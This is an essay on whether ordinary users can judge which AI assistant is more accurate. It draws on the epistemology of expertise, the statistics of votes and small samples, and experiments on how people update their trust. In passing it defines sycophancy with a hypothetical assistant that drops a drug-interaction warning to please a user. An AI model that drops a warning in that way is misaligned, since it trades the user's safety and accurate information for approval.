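# How well ordinary users can judge which AI model is more accurate

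## What users are asked to judge, and what they have to go on

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot answer questions in ordinary prose on almost any subject. People choose among them, rate their answers and sometimes vote on which of two answers is better. Accuracy is part of what makes an answer good, but it is the part users can least often check, because they usually ask about things they don't know. Psychology and statistics can help measure how well people without expert knowledge identify the more accurate answer or assistant. Philosophers have long studied the same question as a problem about whom to believe.

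Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure hurts her back and asks two AI assistants whether she can take ibuprofen for a week. One says that a week at the ordinary dose is fine for most adults and suggests taking it with food. The other advises against it because ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys, and suggests paracetamol instead. Both answers are clear, courteous and four paragraphs long. A pharmacist could probably settle the question quickly, but the pharmacy is closed.

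That case is invented, but such conflicts do occur, even within one answer. *Althea* (2026), a study of a fact-checking tool, includes a test of several assistants on a false claim that the Obamas had sold a house to a man named Wexner. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode rejected the claim. Perplexity's answer called it "mostly true with some clarification" at the start and false at the end, so anyone who read only the start would have got the wrong verdict.

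### Judging, choosing and ranking

The woman with the bad back has to *choose* between two answers. More often, a user sees a single answer and has to *judge* whether to believe it. Sometimes a user wants to know which assistant to rely on from now on, which means *ranking* two models over many questions. People rank models freely. In one Reddit post collected in *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a user wrote that "openai o3 solved most of problems gemini and claude failed to solve" and dismissed another model as too dumb. Another poster in the same collection complained that "everything is a team nowadays" and that people call any rival's product trash.

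Being good at one of these tasks doesn't make a person good at the others. Suppose a reader privately scores each answer's plausibility out of ten and believes anything above five. If she gives true answers an eight and false ones a seven, she will believe them all, including the false ones, when she judges them one at a time. But if she sees a true answer next to a false one, she will pick the true one every time.

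Votes can also rank two models correctly when individual voters judge poorly. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Then only A is right on 32% of questions, only B is right on 12%, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 56%. Suppose also that a voter picks the right answer 60% of the time when only one model is right, and tosses a coin when both are right or both are wrong. She votes for A 52% of the time. Her vote on any one question is almost no evidence of which model is more accurate, but over 10,000 questions A wins by roughly 5,200 to 4,800.

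This depends on her mistakes being random. If B has a warmer manner, so that she picks it 60% of the time when the two are equally right or equally wrong, A's share drops to about 46%. The less accurate model then wins, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong result look more certain.

### Accuracy, confidence and liking

*Accuracy* means the share of a model's answers, or of the separate claims in them, that are true on a stated set of questions. The set has to be stated because the share depends on it. A model can do well on a medical exam and worse on the claims it makes in answers on a public voting site. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that one overall figure for a chatbot's reliability would make sense, because the results vary so much with the topic, the wording of the question and the latest update. Refusals also complicate the figure. The philosopher Thomas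 Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, points out that someone who suspends judgement on nearly everything will rarely be wrong but is not an expert. An assistant that declined every hard question would likewise be accurate mainly because it avoided the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

A user's *discrimination* is how well they tell correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever their general level of trust. Their *calibration* is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. For a well-calibrated user, about 70% of the answers they hold with 70% confidence are true. A user can have either skill without the other, as an invented example with two users and ten answers shows.

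| Answer | True or false | Trusting user's confidence | Wary user's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | True | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | False | 70% | 20% |
| 4 | True | 70% | 65% |
| 5 | True | 70% | 60% |
| 6 | False | 70% | 30% |
| 7 | True | 70% | 55% |
| 8 | True | 70% | 65% |
| 9 | False | 70% | 10% |
| 10 | True | 70% | 60% |
| Overall | 7 of 10 true | 70% on average | 48% on average |

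The trusting user is perfectly calibrated, because she expects seven answers in ten to be true and seven are. But she can't discriminate between true and false answers, since she is equally confident in all of them. There are 21 ways to pair a true answer with a false one from this table, and she could only guess which answer in each pair is true. The wary user would pick the true answer in all 21 pairs, although his confidence averages 22 points too low.

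The difference matters when the two users act on the answers. If each relies on any answer they think is more likely true than not, the trusting user relies on all ten, including the three false ones (researchers call this *overreliance*), while the wary user relies only on the seven true ones. It would be even worse for the trusting user if the three false answers were all about drug doses. So a survey showing that public trust in an assistant is about right on average doesn't show that anyone can spot the assistant's mistakes.

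*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or give way to the user at the expense of truth or independent judgement, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. If the woman had replied that she'd always been fine on ibuprofen, and the second assistant had dropped its warning to please her, that would have been sycophancy. *Approval* covers whatever users report or show they like, including ratings, votes, satisfaction, trust and willingness to return. It would include a five-star rating she might give to the answer that is bad for her kidneys.

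### The novice and the two experts

A user deciding which of two AI models to believe faces a problem that Alvin Goldman described for human advisers in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other. She has no opinions in the field, or none she trusts enough to settle the dispute, and no time to become an expert. Goldman asks whether she can still have good reason to believe one over the other. He traces the question back to Plato, whose Socrates wondered how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. He was also responding to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind.

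Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have when judging between two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Scholars disagree about whether chatbots should be compared to experts. Magnus argues that they shouldn't, because a chatbot has no beliefs and so can be neither knowledgeable nor sincere. Majszak and Sartori, replying to a 2026 paper by Boisseau, defend a weaker version of the comparison, in which AI could be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert. The weaker version seems to be enough for a user who only wants the right answer. Grundmann imagines a man, Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get any answer at once from a world-famous mathematician friend. Max would be a good person to ask, even though he isn't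 a mathematician himself.

**Arguments.** A chatbot user can get as many arguments as they want, but most of what an expert says in support of a view is what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. The woman can check the wording of the warning on the ibuprofen packet, but not a claim about how the drug affects the kidneys. Goldman thinks she can sometimes judge expertise indirectly, by watching how the two sides argue. If one side answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some sign of greater expertise. He considers quickness and smoothness much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have them too.

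Style is a weak sign of accuracy in people, and a weaker one in chatbots. Magnus explains that people who learn to talk like physicists usually pick up some physics on the way, while a language model can produce the talk without that connection. He was writing about the models of 2023 and 2024, and his further conclusion, that a chatbot is indifferent to truth and can never be an authority, looks too strong for models that are now right much more often. His point about style still applies to them, though. If a model writes true and false answers equally fluently, fluency can't help a person choose between them, whether the model errs on 30% of questions or 3%.

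Of 25 people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), 17 were reluctant to trust ChatGPT for medical diagnosis, and one gave as a reason that its responses "always seem very compelling". That is a sensible reason for caution, but it applies equally to every answer, so it wouldn't help anyone find the bad ones.

Unlike a juror listening to two expert witnesses, the woman can paste each assistant's answer into the other and ask for a rebuttal. The rebuttals might reveal a point that one assistant missed, but they might only show which model argues better or gives in more easily.

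**Agreement.** She could ask a third assistant, and if it sides with the second, that looks like two against one. Goldman shows with a little probability theory when such a count means something. Let H be the claim that she should avoid ibuprofen, and let X and Y be two sources that both assert H. Their joint assertion multiplies the odds on H by

P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not H) × P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and not H)

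where P(a | b) is the probability of a given b. The first fraction is what X's word is worth. The second is what Y adds, and it equals one whenever Y is as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y need not be a slavish follower for this to happen.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that X gives the warning 80% of the time when it is warranted and 30% of the time when it isn't. If the woman starts at even odds, X's warning should raise her estimate that it is warranted to 73%. The same warning from an independent Y with the same record would raise it to 88%. If Y merely repeats X, her estimate stays at 73%. If Y agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right and 70% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement raises her estimate only to 77%.

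Agreement between AI assistants is probably closer to repetition than to independent confirmation, since companies train them on large and presumably overlapping portions of the internet, and several of them search the same web pages before answering. Checking an answer elsewhere doesn't always solve this problem. Participants in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, knew they should check its answers, but they often did so using the search engines they believed Copilot had drawn on.

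Not everyone accepts Goldman's argument. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that experts' opinions are independent and count them. Goldman replied that people in one field very often share influences, and that novices can know this. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that the principle behind Goldman's proof is not true in general, because the proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. For someone comparing chatbots, Goldman's reply to Pollock seems stronger than Pollock's suggestion, because the chatbots almost certainly share influences, though she can't know how much.

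Users have few credentials to go on. An AI model's nearest equivalent to a medical degree is a score on a published test or a place in a public ranking. To use either, a user has to decide which testers to believe, which is again a problem of judging who is reliable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that trust in AI should rest on properties that people can verify, including demonstrated competence and openness to falsification. That would give users something to consult, but it is a plan for developers and institutions, and users can't see any of it in a chat window.

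Some people trust a chatbot because it is a machine. For *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults research science questions with Google and with Bing-Chat, the forerunner of Copilot, and then interviewed them. Twelve trusted the chatbot because they thought machines were more objective than people. One of them explained, "This technology knows everything," and asked, "What do I know compared to it?"

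Evidence about an expert's interests is often easy to get and useful when the expert is human. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Such evidence is less useful to someone comparing two chatbots, because both companies have the same interest in keeping her as a user. Sycophancy is also an awkward kind of bias, because it favours whatever each user already thinks.

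Dabran-Zivan and colleagues found that 16 of their 30 participants sought out or favoured material that fitted their existing beliefs, and that the same 16 did so with both tools. One man who disliked disposable bamboo utensils asked the chatbot for their disadvantages, and it listed them.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can check an expert's past work because a statement she can't judge today may be easy to judge later. Almost nobody can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioners can see that a repair worked.

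Chatbot users get a good deal of this evidence, and in some ways more than Goldman's novice does. A user can run computer code to see whether it works. She can also quiz an assistant on her own line of work as often as she likes, which no juror can do with a witness. But accuracy in her line of work may not carry over to pharmacology, and Magnus adds that chatbots are "moving targets" because engineers may have changed the model since she last tested it. The ibuprofen question may also never be settled by an observable event, as a predicted eclipse is. If she takes the pills and feels fine, she has learned very little about whether the warning was right, because most people who run a modest risk come to no harm.

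### Can novices do better than this?

Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". Elizabeth Anderson is much more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012). She argues that citizens don't need to evaluate the science themselves as long as they can recognise a consensus of trustworthy scientists. Using global warming as her example, she argues that this is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web. She also reports that American public opinion on global warming lagged well behind the consensus, and partly blames the country's political discourse.

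Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this hope is misplaced. He grants that people use criteria like Goldman's and that these filter out some bad advice, but in hard cases, applying them well takes expertise that novices lack. A well-prepared industry spokesman will out-argue a real scientist who debates poorly, and people have to know a field to tell whether agreement within it is healthy or groupthink. In his view, the criteria let people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which works for those whose original sources were reliable.

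Anderson's advice is still the better guide for the woman with the bad back, because lisinopril has an official leaflet, and reading it is easier than deciding which of two chatbots is right. Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, since a person can build on whatever the two sides agree about. Her two assistants, for example, may well agree that she should ask about her kidneys.

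People may not do what Anderson says they can. When Dabran-Zivan and colleagues watched participants use Google, all of them consulted at least three sources, and 23 of the 30 went to official sites or academic articles. With the chatbot, half clicked on the links it supplied, mostly to check whether it had summarised them faithfully, which doesn't test whether the sources were good. Nobody using either tool looked for what experts in general thought. The exact counts don't mean much, because this was a small group of people under 40 using a 2023 product while researchers watched. People are probably less careful at home.

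Companies compete for these users. Some people expect users to reward the more accurate assistant over time, because they will see enough failed code, bad advice and outside testing to tell which one is right more often. Others expect users to reward the more pleasing assistant, because they know at once whether an answer pleases them but mostly can't check whether it is true. Economists have long modelled markets in which buyers cannot verify quality.

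## Why a few personal experiences cannot rank two models

Users can reward the more accurate assistant only if they can tell which one it is. Most can judge only from their own experience, usually a few weeks of questions and a handful of mistakes they happened to catch. How reliably that experience identifies the more accurate model depends on how much the two differ in accuracy and how many answers the user can check.

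Suppose model A answers 90% of a user's questions correctly and model B answers 85% correctly. A makes two mistakes for every three of B's, so the choice matters. We can start with conditions that favor the user. She asks both models every question and always learns the correct answer afterwards, and the two models' errors are independent.

### Twenty questions

A alone is right on 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of questions, and B alone is right on 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5%. Exactly one model is therefore right on 22% of questions, and in about 61% of those (13.5/22) it is A. On the other 78%, both are right or both are wrong, so she learns nothing about which is better.

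So one model is right and the other wrong on only four or five of the 20 questions, and on each of those A is only slightly more likely to be the one that is right. The chance that A finishes ahead is the sum, over every number of mistakes A might make, of the probability of that number times the probability that B makes more. A is ahead 59.4% of the time, level 17.3% and behind 23.3%. If she adopts whichever model is ahead and tosses a coin after a tie, she ends up with A about 68% of the time. Her expected accuracy is then 88.4%, so carefully checking 20 questions has gained her less than one percentage point over the 87.5% she would expect from tossing a coin at the start.

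To see how many questions she would need, score each one +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.05, the accuracy gap. The variance is 0.22 − 0.05² = 0.2175, so the standard deviation is 0.466, and the average over n questions has a standard error of 0.466/√n. Statisticians conventionally ask for two things. The lead should be so large that two equally good models would produce one like it only 5% of the time, which takes 1.96 standard errors. And a real gap of this size should produce such a lead 80% of the time (this is called 80% power), which takes another 0.84. So

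0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.466/√n, which gives n = (2.80 × 0.466/0.05)² ≈ 680.

Checking 680 questions at ten a day would take her more than two months, and the company may well have changed the model by then. She would probably see A ahead much sooner, since A leads about 83% of the time after 100 questions, but she needs the other 580 to tell that lead from luck.

Large gaps are much easier to find. If B were right only 60% of the time, about 30 questions would be enough, and A would be ahead after 20 questions 98% of the time. Personal experience can therefore rule out a bad assistant, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones, which is the choice most people now face.

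Real models probably share some mistakes. The table keeps the accuracies at 90% and 85% and varies only how often the models are wrong together.

| | Independent errors | Some shared errors | B wrong wherever A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1.5% | 6% | 10% |
| Models differ in correctness | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| A is the right one when they differ | 61% | 69% | 100% |
| A ahead after 20 questions | 59% | 62% | 64% |
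| Level after 20 questions | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| A behind after 20 questions | 23% | 16% | 0% |
| Questions needed (80% power, 5% level) | about 680 | about 400 | about 150 |

Shared errors make the comparison easier, because fewer of the differences between the models are due to luck, but 20 questions are still too few. If she asks the two models different questions, as people usually do, shared errors don't help, and she needs about 680 questions for each model.

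How much current models' errors overlap seems to depend on the task. *CogGym* (2026), which compared AI models with human participants in published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. However, success meant matching people's judgements, not getting facts right. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found only weak overlap among the successes of six models on visual puzzles, but the best model solved only 9 of the 85 puzzles, so there were few successes to compare. Neither result shows which column of the table fits everyday questions, though I'd guess that most pairs of leading models belong somewhere in the middle.

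### When the user has to guess

Now take away the answer key. The user votes as in the earlier example of two models that were right 80% and 60% of the time: she picks the right answer with probability q when exactly one model is right, and otherwise tosses a coin. A's share of her votes is

0.135q + 0.085(1 − q) + 0.78/2 = 1/2 + (0.90 − 0.85) × (2q − 1)/2.

A's share of the votes exceeds 50% by the accuracy gap times (2q − 1)/2. This holds whether or not the models make the same errors, since the gap is the only thing about their accuracy that matters. At q = 0.5 the user is guessing, and the votes split evenly. At q = 0.7 the excess is 0.05 × 0.4/2 = 0.01, so A wins 51% of the votes. Even a user who always recognised the right answer would give A only 52.5%, because she would still be choosing at random on 78% of the questions.

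After 20 votes with q = 0.7, A leads 45% of the time and B leads 38% of the time. Detecting a 51% share of the votes with the same power and significance as before takes about 19,600 votes. No individual will cast that many, but a popular website can collect them.

With the 80% and 60% models, a ten-point lean towards the weaker one's warmer manner was enough to reverse the result. A and B are much closer, so a far smaller lean is enough. Suppose that on those 78% of questions voters lean towards B's style, choosing B with probability 0.5 + t. A then loses 0.78t of the vote, which cancels its one-point edge when t = 0.01/0.78, or about 0.013. So the two models tie in the vote if voters choose B in 51.3% of these cases instead of 50%. With perfect judges, the lean would have to be about 3.2 points to produce a tie.

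A lean of 1.3 points is tiny, and style does affect real votes, though voters don't necessarily prefer flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants rated a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. The arithmetic is the same whatever voters like about B, as long as it is unrelated to accuracy.

### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it leaves

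If the lean towards B is two points instead of 1.3, A's expected share falls to about 49.4%. B, the less accurate model, is then ahead about 63% of the time after 1,000 votes, 87% after 10,000, and practically always after 100,000.

There are two kinds of error in such a count. One is random: a voter misreads an answer, or happens to draw a question that suits B. Errors like these fall on both sides and shrink as votes accumulate. The other is a bias that voters share, and it stays the same size. If b is the shared bias and σ² the variance of one vote's random error, the expected squared error of the average of n independent votes is

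b² + σ²/n.

Only the second term, the random error, depends on the number of votes, n. In this example, the lean in voters' taste shifts A's share by about 1.6 percentage points, while the random error is about 50/√n points. The two are equal at roughly 1,000 votes. Beyond that, taste causes most of the error, so collecting more votes does little to reduce the total.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result about majorities, the jury theorem, in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, a majority of three or more voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With p = 0.51, a majority of 101 voters is right 58% of the time,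 a majority of 1,001 is right 74%, and a majority of 10,001 is right 98%. If p is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches zero as the number grows. With p = 0.49, a majority of 10,001 is right only 2% of the time.

The theorem is a good reason to trust large votes when p is known to be above 50%. But for two models five points apart, p starts at 51% with q = 0.7, and a slight taste shared by voters is enough to push it below 50%.

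If half the voters in a crowd like brisk answers and half like chatty ones, the two preferences largely cancel, and only the average lean remains. But if a single user likes chatty answers, her judgments will lean towards the chattier model however many questions she asks, and because she is judging alone, she has no way to notice.

### Small samples and shared screenshots

People tend to expect a small sample to resemble the whole it came from. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked research psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that a repeat with 10 more subjects would be significant on its own. The median estimate was 85%, when a reasonable figure was about 48%. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%. Since even trained researchers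 expected too much from a small sample, it is understandable that a user would draw conclusions about a model from ten answers.

Small samples vary a lot. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly, model B answers 85% correctly, and a million people each ask both models 20 questions. About 39,000 of them will never see B make a mistake, and about 43,000 will see A get at least five answers wrong. Any of these people could report their experience honestly and in detail, and might reasonably advise a friend to use B, even though A is more accurate.

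Screenshots of failures are worse evidence than an ordinary small sample, because people choose what to post and rarely post routine correct answers, such as a conversion from ounces to grams. The number of failures posted depends on how many people use a model, how often it errs, and how likely users are to share an error. If A has four times as many users as B, and users of both models ask the same number of questions and are equally likely to post errors, A will produce about 2.7 times as many screenshots of failures, although it is the more accurate model. The screenshots don't show how many people use each model or how many answers were right.

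The AI mistakes that spread online are also unrepresentative. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of elementary questions for AI models, starting from widely shared posts of AI blunders on X and Reddit. Their own questions had to meet "virality criteria", which required a task to be simple to explain, easy for an ordinary person, and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. These criteria are good for finding weaknesses, but a person whose impression of AI comes from widely shared posts has seen mostly the errors that look most absurd, and may know nothing about how the same models do on questions about tax or medicine.

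A genuine screenshot of a model's mistake shows that the model can fail in that way, and a user who depends on exactly that task has reason to take it seriously. But one screenshot is very weak evidence about which of two models fails more often.

### What people infer from one answer

Besides counting right and wrong answers, people draw conclusions from *which* questions a model got right or wrong. Someone who sees a chatbot get a simple sum wrong may stop trusting it with algebra but still ask it about films.

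In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people believe about a model's chance of answering one question correctly after seeing its answer to another, which they called the human generalization function. People in their survey estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

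For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used it to pick more of them, ending with 18,972 examples. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, the model gave the first a higher chance of doing so 81% of the time. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so failures seem to carry more weight than successes.

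This matters because people choose what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in human hands as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of use that a person gives to question x after getting to know model f, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a fixed test, a model that gets everything right that its rival does, and more besides, can never score lower. In use it can. In their example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else, and people use it only for arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. People see it succeed at the hard subject and trust it with all three. If they use it equally for each, it is right two-thirds of the time, and the weaker model is right every time.

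They then compared eight models of the period with what people would expect of them. For a user who would rely on a model whenever it had more than a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from zero to one. For a user who demanded 99%, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first at 0.392. I wouldn't make much of that reversal, because the gap is small, the language model trained on the survey predicted people's expectations in this step, and all eight systems are now obsolete. The general argument is stronger than this result. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) takes a different approach and similarly concludes that a model that is very good on average can be hard to use well if people can't tell where it fails.

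Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, think people guess wrong about where a model fails because they expect the problems that are hard for people to be hard for AI too. They gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult. Its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems, and it failed about a fifth of both the easy and the hard ones.

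They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on such problems, and another 222 to predict a random person's. Those judging ChatGPT expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. They were too optimistic about the easy problems and too pessimistic about the hard ones. Next, participants saw ChatGPT's result on one other problem. A success raised their expectations by an estimated 13 points more if the problem was hard for people than if it was easy, and a failure lowered them by about 5 points more if the problem was easy. These inferences would make sense for a human pupil, since a child who can't add probably can't do algebra, but they were wrong for that version of ChatGPT.

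More experience didn't fully correct it. In a second experiment, participants delegated 60 problems one at a time, either to a person or to an AI, and saw each result. People were better at the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI at the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to split the work. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a humanlike presentation, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain black box. The best split was chosen by 55% of participants with Morgan and 73% with the black box. These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier, larger sample, participants had less information about how hard the problems were. Fewer of them gave the AI everything when it was a black box, but no more of them chose the best split.

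Dreyfuss and Raux also tested the idea on a real product, a parenting chatbot called Dewey. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some of the mistakes were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice about where to install it is at least close to the question, while advice about baby food is bizarre. After seeing the closer misses, 49% chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after the bizarre ones. This is good evidence that a bizarre mistake reduces trust in a chatbot more than an ordinary one, even when neither answer helps. About 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and 6 (1.3%) in the second went on to use Dewey, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. The parents weren't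 necessarily unreasonable, since a bizarre answer might be a sign of a deeper fault, but Dewey was mostly accurate, so in this case the bizarre answers were a poor guide to its accuracy.

Other work fits the idea that people use themselves as the standard for judging AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. Their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

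The newest direct test of whether an AI tool's failures on easy tasks put people off more than failures on hard ones found no clear difference. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. More failures did lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

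That second effect was small. Someone who assumed the tool would keep failing at the rate seen in the ten attempts, and who cared only about expected winnings, would bid 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Participants' bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Part of the reason may be that they had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted they could do it well. Still, they seem to have adjusted their bids in the right direction, but by much less than the record justified.

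Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found the same slow updating with a more exact measure. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten items each. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about pictures. After every item, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right. Their estimates moved about half as far as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

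Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher a participant rated the assistant at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. So a person who had finished with a rating of 90% would begin an unrelated task about 20 points more trusting than one who had finished at 30%. Some carry-over is a sensible first guess, because a model that is good at one thing is often better at others. Biswas and colleagues therefore seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational. But an earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they don't.

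In these results, people learn too slowly from a steady stream of checked answers but may learn too much from one vivid answer, particularly if it looks like a mistake no person would make. The diagram experiment suggests that this overreaction depends on the setting. For someone comparing two assistants, slow learning is the lesser problem, because if she is equally slow with both, she will still come to prefer the better one eventually. Carry-over can do more harm, because a good week of travel planning with B makes her more inclined to trust B on medical questions, where she can seldom check the answers.

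### One try at an easy question

A user who tests a model usually asks each question once. If the answer is right, she concludes that the model can handle that kind of question, though it may only do so most of the time. If a model answers a question correctly on 80% of attempts, she would have to ask it 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. If it succeeds on 97% of attempts, she would have to ask 99 times.

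Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to measure this. It has 544 questions in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers put the questions to 18 models several times.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a problem family, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five were able to solve every family when one success in four tries was enough. Across the 18 models, scores were about 8 to 80 points lower under the strict standard than under this lenient one.

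These percentages don't apply to everyday use. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder for AI than a random set of easy questions. And 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception problems, which may never affect someone who only types. But anyone can check the answers to these questions at a glance. If users miss some of a model's unreliability here by trying a question only once, they will miss more when they can't recognize a wrong answer.

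A user who asked each model every question on the exam once would also struggle to rank the leaders. She would need about 1,140 questions, more than twice as many as the exam contains, to separate a model that scores 98% from one that scores 96%, assuming independent errors and the same standards of proof as before.

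## Experiments on telling a right answer from a wrong one

How quickly users can find the more accurate of two models depends on q, the chance that a user picks the right answer when only one model has it. The values used so far, 60% and 70%, are assumptions. Experiments can measure something close to q. Researchers show people without expert knowledge AI answers already known to be right or wrong, one at a time, and record what those people believe.

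Such an experiment can measure overreliance and discrimination separately. Someone who accepts 80% of wrong answers and 99% of right ones relies too much on the AI, but she can still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) directly measured how well people can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025. The researchers recruited 301 Americans online and showed each of them 40 questions with an AI's answers. Some participants got multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. In the main experiment, 122 of the participants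 read each model's ordinary explanation of its answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

The researchers used errors the models made on their own rather than planting them. They chose questions on which the models ranged from unsure to nearly certain, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and the researchers used these probabilities to tell how sure a model was. Users don't normally see them.

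Steyvers and colleagues scored discrimination by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right one had received the higher confidence. This score is called the area under the curve (AUC). Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
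| People reading its explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities separated the two much better, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from their explanations.

Calibration was poor too. The study measured it by sorting estimates into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

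ECE = Σ (share of estimates in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|.

In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.29, meaning that people's confidence differed from the true accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from people trusting the models too much.

Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also gave their own answer after reading the model's. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. Overruling the model therefore didn't help them, but the questions were hard and few participants knew the subjects.

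If q were 0.59, a model that is right 90% of the time would win only 50.45% of votes against one that is right 85% of the time. Detecting that lead would take about 97,000 votes, compared with 19,600 at q = 0.7. This estimate is rough because Steyvers and colleagues paired answers to *different* questions. Users may find it easier to judge two conflicting answers to the same question, since the conflict shows that at least one is wrong.

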